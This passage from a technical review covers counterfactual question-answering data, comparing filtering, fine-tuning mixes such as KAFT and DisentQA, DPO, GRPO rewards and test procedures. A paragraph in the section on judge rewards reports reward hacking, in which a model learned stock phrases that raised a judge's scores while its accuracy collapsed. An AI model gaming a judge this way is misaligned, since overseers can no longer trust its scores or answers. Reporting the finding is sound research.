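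How much a filter like this removes depends on the models it uses. The weak filter in *Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA* uses six T5 models trained on the same data. They differ only in their random starting points, so they probably make many of the same mistakes. The filter discarded so few examples that chance must account for part of the small improvement found by hand checks.

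With counterfactual data, the good examples that a filter discards because the model answers them incorrectly are often the most useful ones. A model that answers "Warsaw" after reading a clear passage about Vilnius has the fault that the training should correct. A filter that requires the model to answer "Vilnius" removes that pair and keeps the ones the model already answers correctly.

Kehelella and Dutta's results show how large this loss could be. On TriviaQA passages with randomly swapped answers, their T5 teacher gave the substitute 58.3% of the time and their Qwen2.5 teacher 31.5%. So for at least 26.8% of the pairs, T5 gave the substitute and Qwen2.5 did not. A filter based on Qwen2.5's answers would reject all of these pairs, even though poor editing can't easily explain Qwen2.5's failures on them.

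Rejecting these pairs is reasonable for distillation, because a student that imitates the teacher would also learn to answer "Warsaw". But if a developer wants to make Qwen2.5 itself more faithful to its passages, the same filter would remove much of what the model needs to learn. A test set filtered this way would also make the model look more faithful than it is.

Two older remedies for lost examples don't carry over well:

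- *End-to-End Synthetic Data Generation for Domain Adaptation of Question Answering Systems* (2020) ranks questions and answers by how likely the generating model finds them, partly because examples that defeat a filtering model may still be good. With counterfactual data, this could favour unsurprising substitutes.
- *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) gives an example a new label when at least two models agree on a different answer. With counterfactual data, two models could easily agree on "Warsaw" from memory, and the new label would then reward recall.

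It is better to test separately whether the passage supports the substitute and whether the target model follows it, rather than combining the two as these filters do. A reasoning model from another family, or a person, can run the first test. The target model's own answers then divide the valid pairs into easy and hard ones, and the hard ones stay in the training set. If the judge's own knowledge still interferes, it may help to replace the names in the question, passage and answers with invented ones for the first test alone, as Liu and colleagues did to prevent recall.

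Labels based on a model's answers need updating when the model changes. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) reuses questions from Xie and colleagues' dataset, whose "memory answers" came from GPT-4. It therefore puts the questions to every model again without a passage and keeps only those that each model shows it can answer correctly.

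## Fine-tuning: the mix of examples and the target answers

In fine-tuning, the model receives a question with its passage, and each training step adjusts its weights to make the target answer more likely. The dataset builder has to choose which other examples to mix with the counterfactual ones, and what the model should output for each example.

### Why counterfactual examples are not enough

Every counterfactual example has an answer in its passage, so a model trained only on these examples can learn to extract an answer from any text, even one that doesn't answer the question. For example, if the question is where Marie Curie was born and the passage says only that she left Warsaw to study in Paris, the model might well answer "Paris".

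Experiments with unaltered passages show how strong this habit can become. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* describes two Llama models fine-tuned only on passages that contained the answer. They then answered every test question whose passage lacked the answer, although the prompt told them to reply "I don't know" in such cases.

Training with a passage every time can also weaken recall. *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025) compares models fine-tuned with and without passages. Those trained with passages did better when the test supplied one, but about the same or worse when it didn't, perhaps because they had gradually forgotten facts they no longer needed to recall. In a further test on 11 datasets, the average score was 59.2 after training on the original data and 53.6 after training on a version that contradicted the model's knowledge. Most of these datasets don't test knowledge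 conflicts, so the drop is mainly in ordinary reading.

Builders therefore combine four kinds of example. The table shows the target answers in the two best-known designs, KAFT (Li et al.) and DisentQA (Neeman et al.), for a model that has learned that Curie was born in Warsaw.

| Kind of example | Passage | KAFT target | DisentQA target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Gives Warsaw as her birthplace | Warsaw (from context) | contextual: Warsaw, parametric: Warsaw |
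| Counterfactual | Gives Vilnius as her birthplace | Vilnius (from context) | contextual: Vilnius, parametric: Warsaw |
| Irrelevant | Does not give her birthplace | Warsaw (irrelevant context) | contextual: unanswerable, parametric: Warsaw |
| No passage | None | Warsaw (empty context) | contextual: unanswerable, parametric: Warsaw |

### Adding counterfactual examples to ordinary data

Longpre and colleagues used a simpler mix. They first fine-tuned T5 on Natural Questions, pairing each question with the top passage from a search system. For a second version of the model, they added a copy of every example whose passage contained a replaceable answer, and swapped that answer for a random one of the same type. The copies equalled 25% of the original training set, or 20% of the new mix.

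| Test questions | Memorization ratio | Exact match on original passages |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the training set | 29.5% → 2.6% | 70.9% → 64.9% |
| New questions, answers seen in training | 27.1% → 1.9% | 62.7% → 64.2% |
| New questions, new answers | 1.5% → 0.0% | 32.9% → 40.0% |
| NewsQA (questions about news articles) | 9.3% → 0.6% | 21.4% → 25.8% |

The score on the training questions drops by 6.0 points, although the paper prints the drop as 5.0. The drop may matter little in practice, because a model that has memorized the training answers can score well on those questions without reading the passages, and the new training discourages answering from memory.

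The gains on new answers and on NewsQA are more useful, but the counterfactual answers may not explain all of the improvement. The search system often returned passages without the answer, while every added copy had a passage that contained an answer, so the new mix was both larger and, on average, cleaner. Adding unaltered copies of the same examples would have separated these effects, but Longpre and colleagues don't report such a test.

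### KAFT: an order of priority

Li and colleagues wanted models to follow relevant passages without being misled by irrelevant ones. They set this order of priority:

relevant passage > the model's stored knowledge > irrelevant passage

A passage counts as relevant only if it entails an answer to the question. If M is the model before fine-tuning and M′ the model afterwards, the training targets are

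- M′(passage + question) = the answer in the passage, if the passage is relevant
- M′(passage + question) = M(question), if it is irrelevant or missing

The second line means that the target is whatever the model answered before fine-tuning, even if that answer was wrong. Suppose a model has stored Kraków as Curie's birthplace. If the passage is irrelevant, the model's target is "Kraków (irrelevant context)". If the target were "Warsaw", the model would have to give an answer found neither in the passage nor in its memory. It could do so only by learning a new fact and ignoring the passage, which KAFT is supposed to train it not to do.

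This choice means that the builder needs a new dataset for each model and that some targets are false. Li and colleagues keep false targets rare. When they pair a SQuAD question with a randomly drawn passage, they give examples with a correct stored answer a sampling weight of 0.33 and those with a wrong one 0.03. They also suggest, but did not try, recalculating the model's no-passage answer at each training step, which would avoid the separate datasets but require a second pass through the model.

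The model's tags in brackets label the source it used, so a program can read them and remove them before showing the answer. But a language model writes from left to right, so a tag written after the answer comes too late to affect it. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) instead puts a marker in the prompt of training examples that the model can't answer well without the supplied text. After training, a developer can add the same marker to a prompt to make the model give more weight to a passage.

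The easy irrelevant passages come from random examples and usually concern another subject, while the hard ones cover the right subject but don't answer the question. SQuAD 2.0, an extended version of SQuAD, already contains hard passages of this kind with human labels. For TriviaQA, Li and colleagues use search results that contain none of the known wordings of the answer. They also make some relevant passages harder by shuffling the sentence that contains the answer among unrelated sentences.

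### KAFT's results

One test question asks which rock group Dave Gilmour and Roger Waters were in, and the altered passage names the Rolling Stones. T5 XXL answered "The Rolling Stones (from context)" when fine-tuned with KAFT, and "Pink Floyd" when fine-tuned the standard way, in which the label is always the true answer.

After KAFT, PaLM 540B followed altered passages 24 times as often as it did after standard fine-tuning. Since no rate can exceed 100%, the standard model must have followed them at most about 4% of the time. KAFT was the only kind of fine-tuning that consistently made models follow altered passages more often than before fine-tuning. Models were about as accurate on ordinary questions after KAFT as after standard fine-tuning.

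To measure robustness to irrelevant passages, Li and colleagues used questions from SQuAD 2.0 whose passages don't contain an answer. PaLM 540B avoided extracting an answer from the passage 6 times as often after KAFT as after standard fine-tuning, and 1.6 times as often as before any fine-tuning. Training only on relevant passages gave the worst robustness. The test is lenient, because a model passes if fewer than half the words in its answer occur in the passage, whether or not the answer makes sense. For example, the KAFT model passed with the answer "In museums (irrelevant context)" when the question was how British art survived in Normandy and the passage was about Norman art in Britain.

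In the ablations, Li and colleagues reduced the share of one kind of example at a time while training T5 XXL. The model followed altered passages less often when trained on fewer counterfactual examples, and extracted answers from irrelevant passages more often when trained on fewer of those. Each change had little effect on the other behaviour, although counterfactual examples made the model slightly less robust to irrelevant passages. Training on more ordinary data did not replace these examples, as UnifiedQA v2, a model of similar size trained on 20 question-answering datasets, did worse than KAFT on both tests.

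### How noisy labels teach a model to ignore passages

Part of the improvement came from removing bad examples. The table shows the share of altered TriviaQA passages that the models followed after four kinds of training without counterfactual examples.

| Training data | PaLM 62B | T5 XXL |
|---|---|---|
| The true answer is always the label, even if the passage doesn't support it | 15% | 37% |
| The model's own answer is the label if the passage doesn't contain the true one | 20% | 51% |
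| The same, with stricter filters for relevance | 33% | 54% |
| The same filters, with TriviaQA left out | 52% | 69% |

In the first row, when the passage doesn't support the label and the model doesn't know the answer, the text can't help the model reduce its error, so training rewards it for ignoring the passage. Relabelling these examples removes most of that reward, and the stricter filters catch more of them.

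TriviaQA still had the most such errors after filtering, and leaving it out gave both models their largest gain. Noise may not explain all of that gain, because the test passages also came from TriviaQA. A model trained on TriviaQA had more opportunity to memorize its answers, and Longpre and colleagues found that memorization was worst for answers from the training data.

Longpre and colleagues also tested the effect of passage quality by training T5 on passages that the search system had ranked first, then on passages from further down its list. The memorization ratio rose as fewer of the training passages contained the answer. Training on passages that people had matched to the questions reduced it. So a builder who can't make counterfactual examples can still reduce memorization considerably by cleaning ordinary ones.

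### DisentQA: one answer from each source

Neeman and colleagues trained T5 to give two answers at once, one from the passage and one from memory. An application could then warn its user when the answers differ. The training data has 85,540 factual examples, 30,653 counterfactual ones, 85,540 with a random passage and 85,540 with no passage. All of them use the same questions from Natural Questions, so the question alone doesn't indicate whether the passage will contain an answer.

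They also trained versions that give a single answer, on different combinations of examples. The test set has 1,365 questions, and the results below are for the 11-billion-parameter model.

| Training examples | Correct, original passage | Correct, altered passage | Replies "unanswerable" to a random passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 79.3% | 66.8% | – |
| Factual and counterfactual | 80.7% | 79.6% | – |
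| Factual, random and no passage | 80.8% | 69.3% | 27.7% |
| All four | 78.3% | 85.0% | 99.3% |
| All four, with two answers | 78.1% | 84.9% | 99.5% |

The combination worked much better than either addition alone. Even after 85,540 examples with random passages, the single-answer model in the third row failed to recognize most new random passages. Adding counterfactual examples almost eliminated these failures. Neeman and colleagues examined the failures of the matching two-answer model and found that it had given the same answer twice in every case, often by repeating its remembered answer where the passage's answer belonged. The two answers always agree in factual examples, so training on them doesn't discourage this repetition. Counterfactual examples require the model to check the passage.

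Li and colleagues found less interaction between the two kinds of example, possibly because KAFT trains the model to answer from memory when the passage is irrelevant, whereas that answer is wrong under DisentQA.

In the table, the models trained on all four kinds of example did better on altered passages than on the originals, which is suspicious because the questions were the same. Neeman and colleagues suggest that the models may have detected that the altered text was slightly unnatural. Part of the score on altered passages might then come from detecting the edit.

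The full two-answer model did slightly worse than the factual-only model on original passages. It was marked wrong on 73 questions that the factual-only model got right. In 14 of these, the full model gave the right answer in different words, and in 6 it chose another valid answer. In only 8 did it refuse to answer when the passage contained the answer.

### Is the second answer really from memory?

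The accuracy of the memory answer depended on the passage, so the model was not answering from memory alone. Accuracy was 31.1% with no passage, 30.2% with a random one, 44.7% with an altered one and 74.9% with the original. Altered passages probably help because they still contain clues to the original answer. When the passage named the actor Freddie Highmore as the first person on the Moon, the model correctly gave "Freddie Highmore" from the passage and "Neil Armstrong" from memory. But when a passage credited psychoanalysis to Robert Remak instead of Sigmund Freud, the model gave Remak as both answers. The two answers matched for 18.5% of altered passages, a large improvement on the 92.5% for a model trained without examples that had a random passage or none.

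The memory answers also depend heavily on the fine-tuning data. For questions whose answers had never appeared in training, accuracy with no passage was 7.4%, compared with 9.8% for a model trained to answer without passages. This dependence may partly come from the choice of target. DisentQA always uses the dataset's true answer as the memory target, even if the model couldn't produce it before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning adds to the memory that the second answer is supposed to reflect. KAFT's target avoids this.

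### Evidence from newer models

These experiments with T5 and PaLM date from 2021 and 2022, and the best mix for those models may not suit current ones. Jeripity Venkata found that several leading models of 2026 follow a single false sentence more than 97% of the time without any special training, so they need counterfactual examples less than T5 did. But open-weight models, at least, still commonly answer when the passage doesn't help. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* covers 39 of them, including Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, and 35 answered without support much more often than they wrongly refused.

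*CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) adapts KAFT's four kinds of example to newer models, including several versions of Qwen 2.5. It reports nearly perfect scores with conflicting passages on short, artificial statements such as "Thomas Ong is a citizen of Pakistan", but smaller gains on Natural Questions and on real fact-checking evidence. On Natural Questions, the fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B gave the passage's answer 74.2% of the time, averaged over supporting and conflicting passages. With irrelevant passages, it kept the answer it gave without a passage only 46.3% of the time. One question was where a television series was filmed, and the passage listed its cast and broadcaster but no location. A fine-tuned model answered "ABC", the network. So including irrelevant passages in the mix doesn't guarantee that a model will ignore them.

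The effect can also differ between models. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) reports that fine-tuning raised GPT-4o's accuracy when the prompt contained an irrelevant supposition, but lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B.

*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* comes closest to a study of proportions, though it didn't vary the share of counterfactual examples. It varied the share of training passages that contain the answer from 0% to 100%, with "I don't know" as the target for the rest. The three models, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B, were best at switching between answering and refusing when the share was near 50%. They were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own attempts, so the best share for fine-tuning on fixed targets could be different.

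A second experiment in the same paper shows why the source of each kind of example matters. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on questions that needed several facts, always paired with sufficient passages, and questions that needed one fact, always paired with insufficient passages. It learned to answer or refuse based on the type of question. In testing, it answered 63.4% of the several-fact questions whose passages were insufficient and refused 61.7% of the single-fact questions whose passages were sufficient. When the training data paired both types of question with both types of passage, these error rates fell to 18.1% and 7.7%.

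The balanced training also made models follow altered passages more often, even though it included no counterfactual examples. On questions from Bi and colleagues' dataset, Llama 3.1 8B gave the substitute answer 47.0% of the time, up from 29.6%. Its refusal rate hardly changed, so the gain came from replacing wrong answers with right ones. Qwen3-4B improved less, from 36.9% to 40.7%. This fits the older finding that training on clean ordinary data accounts for part of the improvement.

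Factual examples can cause problems too, by reducing a model's reliance on the passage. *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found that this reliance rises early in general instruction tuning, then falls as training continues. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) attributes the fall to examples the model can already answer from memory, since training on them strengthens recall. It adds Bi and colleagues' counterfactual data to offset the effect. Another remedy is to choose factual examples that the model can't answer without the passage.

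Models such as Llama and Qwen process the passage and the answer as one continuous text, so the training loss can include both or only the answer. Including only the answer is safer. *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* reports that including the passage in the loss improved recall when no passage was given but weakened reliance on the passage when there was one. With counterfactual examples, including the passage would also train the model to reproduce false statements.

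### A worked mix of 10,000 examples

The published mixes differ widely. The shares below for KAFT come from multiplying the sampling weights in the paper, and those for the other two come from example counts.

| | Factual | Counterfactual | Irrelevant or no passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | 80%, including passages without the answer | 20% | None labelled as such |
| KAFT | 49% | 5% | 46% |
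| DisentQA | 30% | 11% | 60% |

The following mix is an illustration, and no experiment has tested these exact numbers. It is for an assistant that should follow relevant passages but may otherwise answer from memory. It uses 4,000 questions, 1,500 of which the model can answer without a passage.

| Kind of example | Number | Target | Reason for the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 4,000 | The original answer | Most passages in use will be true. For 2,500 of the questions, the model has to read because it doesn't know the answer. |
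| Counterfactual | 1,500 | The substitute answer | This gives each known question one conflict, and 15% lies within the published range of 5% to 20%. |
| Irrelevant, same subject | 2,000 | The model's own earlier answer, or "I don't know" | These resemble the mistakes of a real search system, so they outnumber the random passages. |
| Irrelevant, random | 1,000 | The same | They are easy to make but also easy to recognize, so a smaller number should do. |
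| No passage | 1,500 | The same | They preserve the ability to answer from memory. |

The passage contains the answer in 5,500 of the 10,000 examples. This is close to KAFT's balance and to the even split that worked best in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*. For a system that must answer only from its documents, the target in the last three rows should always be "I don't know".

The builder also has to keep the fine-tuned model from learning shortcuts. Each question should appear with more than one kind of passage, so that the model can't infer the target answer from the question's topic. To make the same-subject passages, a language model can remove the answer from 1,000 original passages and 1,000 altered ones. Without these edited passages, the fine-tuned model could learn that an edited passage always contains an answer. The same language model should also reword about 1,000 of the factual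 passages without changing their answers, so that the fine-tuned model can't use signs of editing to identify false answers.

The counterfactual share is the least certain number here. A builder could train three versions of the model with 500, 1,500 and 3,000 counterfactual examples, adjusting the number of factual examples to keep the total at 10,000. The builder could then compare the versions on altered, original and irrelevant passages kept out of training. If the model already follows nearly all altered passages before fine-tuning, 500 counterfactual examples may be plenty.

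## Training with preference pairs and rewards

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model one answer to imitate. Preference training also gives it a worse answer to avoid, and reinforcement learning scores answers that the model writes itself. Both can start from the same counterfactual examples.

### From an example to a pair

A counterfactual example comes with a substitute answer and an original one, so a program can turn it into two opposing responses. Bi and colleagues do this with ConFiQA, their dataset of passages written by GPT-4 and then altered by a program. One question asks for the head of state of the country where the footballer Bobby Moore holds citizenship. The altered passage makes Moore an American and Željko Komšić the American president. Sentence templates then produce responses along these lines:

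- **Faithful (preferred):** Moore is a citizen of the United States. Its head of state is Željko Komšić.
- **Stubborn (rejected):** Moore is a citizen of the United Kingdom. Its head of state is Charles III.

The pair doesn't cover every mistake a model could make. For example, neither response accepts that Moore is American and then recalls the real American president.

Templates keep the two responses about equally long, which matters because a model can learn from differences in length instead of content during preference training. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) warns that if the preferred responses tend to be shorter, the model learns to write much shorter answers. The paper uses only pairs whose lengths differ by at most about 10%. Stubborn responses collected from a real model would often exceed this limit. For example, Llama-3-8B answered that J.R.R. Tolkien wrote *The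 Silmarillion*, "not Hikaru Nakamura", which takes more words than naming an author.

### The loss, with one pair worked through

Bi and colleagues train on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO) and call the result Context-DPO. For a faithful response F and a stubborn response S, the loss is

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(π(F) / π₀(F)) − ln(π(S) / π₀(S))])

- π(F) is the probability that the model in training gives to F after reading the passage and question.
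- π₀(F) is the probability from a frozen copy of the model, saved before training. The ratio therefore measures how much training has changed the probability of F. The terms for S work the same way.
- β sets how strongly a change counts. With a larger β, a smaller change is enough to bring the loss near zero, so the model stays closer to the frozen copy.
- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts the result into a number between 0 and 1.

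Before training, both ratios are 1, so the loss is −ln σ(0), or 0.69. The example below uses invented probabilities for the Moore pair and β = 0.5.

| Log probability | Before | After some training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful (Komšić) | −12 | −10 | +2 |
| Stubborn (Charles III) | −6 | −8 | −2 |

The bracket is now 2 − (−2) = 4, and the loss is −ln σ(2), or 0.13. But the stubborn response is still about seven times as likely as the faithful one, because the loss depends on how far the two have moved, not on which is more likely. The loss would also be 0.13 if the faithful response had fallen to −13 and the stubborn one to −11. A builder therefore has to check the model's answers as well as the loss.

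When both responses in a preference pair begin with the same words, those words cancel out of the loss. In a pair about Kyiv, both responses begin "Kyiv is located in the continent of", so only "South America" and "Europe" affect the loss. In supervised fine-tuning, the shared words also contribute to the loss.

### Context-DPO's results

The table shows how often four chat models gave the passage's answer on ConFiQA. The "Bob" prompt, which involves no training, presents the passage as something Bob said and asks what the answer is in Bob's opinion.

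| | Single fact: untrained | "Bob" prompt | Supervised | DPO | Every link false: untrained → DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.5% | 77.3% | 63.2% | 92.3% | 38.8% → 52.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.8% | 32.7% | 36.9% | 69.7% | 21.7% → 48.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3% | 60.3% | 39.4% | 78.6% | 14.1% → 46.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | 24.0% | 58.0% | 24.8% | 74.3% | 10.0% → 54.9% |

DPO did best in every row, although the prompt alone produced about two thirds of Qwen2's gain on single facts. Questions like the one about Moore, where every link in the chain is false, remained hard. The training also generalized to altered passages from Natural Questions, where the four models gave the substituted answer 51–61% of the time before DPO and 89–98% afterwards.

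### Why imitation did so little

The gains in the supervised column are surprisingly small. Bi and colleagues trained on the same faithful responses, but no model gained more than 1.7 points on single facts, even though supervised training had worked well for Longpre and colleagues and for Li and colleagues. Bi and colleagues argue that models learn the goal better from a comparison between two responses than from a single response, but there are other possible explanations.

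Because the responses are templated, much of each target sentence repeats the question, and the answer accounts for less of the loss. This should slow learning, but it's hard to see why learning would almost stop, since the model still has to predict "South America" where its memory suggests "Europe".

Unlike the T5 and PaLM models used in the earlier studies, chat models have already learned to act as assistants, which may include correcting falsehoods. But they can still learn from supervised examples. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, fine-tuned the chat version of Llama-3-8B on 10,000 short answers, half of them counterfactual. Its accuracy on ConFiQA rose from 58.2% to 70.3%, compared with 72.9% when they trained it with Context-DPO. Qwen2.5-7B reached 69.8% with supervised fine-tuning and 70.6% with Context-DPO.

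On ConFiQA, Bi and colleagues reject any response that also mentions the original answer or denies the substitute. They score Natural Questions less strictly. On that dataset, the untrained Llama-3-8B gave the substitute in 60.7% of its responses and the original in 69.5%, so at least 30% contained both. Supervised training added only 1.1 points under either rule, so strict scoring doesn't explain the small gain, though it may help explain the low starting point. Si and colleagues asked for "just a few words" and accepted any response that contained the substitute. They measured the untrained Llama-3-8B at 69.7% on single facts, the same score Bi and colleagues report after DPO.

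The training settings seem the most likely explanation. After supervised training, Llama-3-8B gave the original answer 42.2% of the time, compared with 44.3% before, and its exact match stayed at 0.0%, as one would expect if training had hardly changed the model. Bi and colleagues give a batch size but no learning rate or number of passes through the data. Si and colleagues succeeded with different settings, but they also used short answers, so their result doesn't show which difference mattered.

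Llama-2-7B's exact match rose from 0.5% to 64.7% after DPO, even though the preferred responses in training were whole sentences. Training a model to prefer whole sentences shouldn't raise exact match this much, but testing it with a version of the "Bob" prompt that asks for a short answer could. A difference in test prompts might therefore explain part of DPO's lead.

### Rewarding answers that a program can check

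Si and colleagues' own method, CANOE, uses reinforcement learning. They take facts from Wikidata, using the same 41 relations as ConFiQA, and have GPT-4o write a question and passage for each example. The 10,000 examples are of four kinds:

- 2,000 passages state the answer directly.
- 2,000 require the model to chain two to four facts.
- 1,000 mix passages from up to three examples in random order, so the model has to find the relevant one.
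- 5,000 are counterfactual versions of these three kinds. GPT-4o names a real entity similar to the original answer, then writes a passage around the false fact.

The last step avoids the leftover traces of the original answer found in ConFiQA, at the risk that GPT-4o contradicts the false fact.

Training uses a variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes seven responses, each with some reasoning, a long answer in full sentences and a short answer of a few words. Three rules then award one point each:

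1. *Accuracy.* The short answer exactly matches the label.
2. *Proxy.* The program replaces the passage with the long answer and asks the model the question again. The long answer earns the point if the model now gets the right short answer.
3. *Format.* The three parts appear between the correct tags.

GRPO makes responses with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. Suppose the passage says that Marie Curie was born in Vilnius. Three responses answer "Vilnius" in both forms and score 3, while four answer "Warsaw" and score 1 for format. The average is 1.86, so the faithful responses are 1.14 above it and the others 0.86 below. GRPO then scales these differences and uses them to update the model.

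The proxy rule makes long answers easy to check, but it covers only one fact. A long answer that gave Vilnius correctly but invented the rest of Curie's life would still earn the point. But without this rule, the model learned to copy a few words from the passage whatever the task. When asked to summarize an article about a struggling comedy club, it wrote "Comedy clubs". A GPT-4o judge gave this version's long answers a quality score of 23.5, compared with 64.3 for the untrained model and 79.7 for full CANOE.

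### What CANOE improves

The table gives Llama-3-8B's accuracy, and the supervised model is the one trained on CANOE's 10,000 examples.

| | Untrained | Supervised | Context-DPO | CANOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA, altered passages | 58.2% | 70.3% | 72.9% | 80.9% |
| The same questions, true passages | 59.3% | 59.9% | 59.5% | 84.9% |
| Natural Questions, altered passages | 45.2% | 65.7% | 62.3% | 73.4% |
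| FaithEval, counterfactual science questions | 52.0% | 43.0% | 37.5% | 74.6% |

Context-DPO raised scores on ConFiQA's altered passages but not on the true ones, as one would expect if it mainly changed which source the model preferred. CANOE raised scores on both by more than 20 points, so much of its gain must come from better general question answering. The test conditions also helped CANOE, because Si and colleagues let it reason before answering and asked the other models for only a few words.

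In an ablation, Si and colleagues replaced the 5,000 counterfactual examples with factual ones, and average accuracy on the short-answer tests fell from 73.1% to 67.8%. The untrained model scored 51.9%, so training without any counterfactual data still produced three quarters of the gain.

CANOE also improved long answers. A checking model found no unsupported statements in 74.4% of summaries of BBC articles, up from 64.2%.

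### When every attempt gets the same reward

Reinforcement learning doesn't always work this well. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B in nine ways from the same starting point. Their test uses 1,089 facts the model has memorized and puts a false sentence before each one. The percentages exclude answers that match neither the false sentence nor the memorized fact, so each is 100% minus the memorization ratio.

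| Training | Followed the false sentence |
|---|---|
| None | 55.8% |
| GRPO on ordinary questions | 56.9% |
| GRPO on counterfactual examples | 56.6% |
| Supervised, no conflicts | 58.3% |
| Supervised, a mix like KAFT's | 60.2% |
| Supervised, 78% counterfactual | 62.0% |
| DPO on ConFiQA pairs | 64.6% |

The supervised results are further evidence that imitation works on chat models. DPO's lead over it is small here but may be much larger on ConFiQA itself, where DPO raised the rate from 58.6% to 96.4%. The KAFT-style mix reached 90.4% there, though on only 52 usable questions. DPO also had more training, with three passes over 4,500 pairs, while supervised training made two passes over 1,500 examples. On FaithEval, which uses multiple choice, DPO scored 71.6% and the mostly counterfactual mix scored 70.5%.

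GRPO may have failed because it learns only from differences in score within a group of responses. If every response is "Warsaw", they get the same score and the model learns nothing from them. In Gupta and Gupta's training data, all the responses got the same score for 61.3% of the questions. A short round of supervised training before GRPO raised the share of questions where at least one of eight attempts gave the passage's answer from 38.0% to 45.3%. But groups with identical scores remained about as common, and GRPO then added only 0.1 points.

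Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, using small models that play puzzle games. A key usually opens a chest, but when it keeps failing, the player should switch to a hammer. If a model rarely tried the hammer before training, reinforcement learning made it try the hammer even less. Half of the runs learned to switch when about 35 groups of attempts were expected to include a win with the hammer, and nine in ten learned when about 80 were. Some of the runs that failed learned to switch when given four to eight times as much training. The exact numbers may not apply to language models, but the expected number of groups with a success is easy to calculate for them too. If a model has a 5% chance of following a passage, a group of seven independent attempts contains a faithful one 30% of the time, and if the chance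 is 50%, the group almost always contains one.

This may be why CANOE succeeded. Before training, its three models already gave the passage's answer to 47% to 61% of the ConFiQA questions, so many groups probably contained both kinds of response. Gupta and Gupta say their negative result doesn't extend to methods like CANOE, which use synthetic data and tailored rewards.

### Rewards from a judge

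Other work rewards faithfulness without counterfactual examples. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 1,600 ordinary reading questions. An exact-match reward raised its score on FaithEval's counterfactual questions from 28.2% to 61.8%. Much of this gain may come from learning to answer questions, since the model had no prior training as an assistant and its scores on ordinary questions nearly doubled too. Adding a reward for answers that the model itself judged to be supported by the passage "regardless of whether it seems factually correct" raised the score to 70.4%, but lowered average accuracy on the ordinary questions from 62.1% to 57.0%.

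A model can learn to get high scores from a judge without answering correctly. In a separate experiment with maths problems, long training taught the model to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", and the judge's scores kept rising while accuracy collapsed. Using several judges didn't prevent this, but showing the judge the true answer to 1% of the problems largely prevented it. Counterfactual examples could serve the same purpose because each has a known answer.

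Rewarding only the final answer can make the reasoning less faithful. In *GRACE* (2026), such a reward improved a 1.7-billion-parameter model's answers but lowered the faithfulness of its reasoning steps, as scored by another model, from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a reward for each faithful step raised the faithfulness score to 74.6. *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026) also rewards faithful reasoning, but it uses the same judge model for training and its main faithfulness test, so a higher score could partly reflect that judge's preferences.

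*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* doesn't need a judge to assess reasoning, because it is already known which passages contain the answer. If the passage is sufficient, a correct answer gets the highest reward, and a wrong answer still gets more than "I don't know". If the passage is insufficient, only "I don't know" gets a reward. This discourages needless refusals but also encourages the model to guess when it misreads a good passage.

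### What each method needs from the data

| Method | Needed for each example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | The substitute answer as a label | Nothing singles out the remembered answer as the mistake to avoid |
| DPO | A faithful and a stubborn response | The model learns from length or style instead |
| GRPO with rules | A short answer that a program can check | All attempts get the same reward |
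| GRPO with a judge | A passage and a reliable judge | The model learns to please the judge |

A counterfactual example can supply the material for the first three rows, but each uses it differently. For DPO, the stubborn response should contain the answer that the model would give from memory. If a model has wrongly stored Kraków as Curie's birthplace, a rejected response with "Warsaw" discourages a mistake that the model wasn't going to make. The stubborn response can instead use the closed-book answer collected when choosing the questions. For GRPO, the label needs a list of accepted wordings, such as "the US" for "United States of America". Distillation, which Kehelella and Dutta use, also needs a teacher model's outputs.

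The methods also differ in how much computation they need. Supervised fine-tuning processes one response per example and DPO processes two, all written in advance. CANOE generates seven new responses each time it uses a question, then queries the model again to check each long answer. Running a judge adds more computation. *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* used eight H100 processors for training, four of them only to run the judge.

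## Testing whether a model relies on the passage

Counterfactual examples can test models as well as train them, but a single answer is hard to interpret. If a model is given a passage in which Marie Curie was born in Vilnius and still answers "Warsaw", it may have failed to find the answer in the passage, or found it and given its stored answer instead. Testers therefore ask the same question under several conditions and compare the answers.

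### The procedure

1. Ask the question without a passage. Keep it for the main result only if the model answers correctly.
2. Ask again with the original passage.
3. Ask again with the altered passage.
4. Ask again with a passage that doesn't answer the question.
5. Label every answer as original, substitute or other, and report all three counts.

The first step can change the result a great deal. In Lai and Huang's test on events from 2020 to early 2024, GPT-5.1 adopted 42.7% of the planted answers overall, but 33.1% for questions it could answer without a passage and 76.4% for the rest.

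Each request should start a new conversation, because a model's earlier answer can affect the next one. When Jeripity Venkata gave models a false sentence and a question together, GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer 98.4% of the time. The rate fell to 84.0% when GPT-5.5 had already answered the question and the user then presented the sentence as a new source that disagreed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 99.1% to 85.1%, and DeepSeek V3 from about 96% to 53.4%. Running steps 1 and 3 in the same conversation would therefore make some models seem much less likely to follow the passage.

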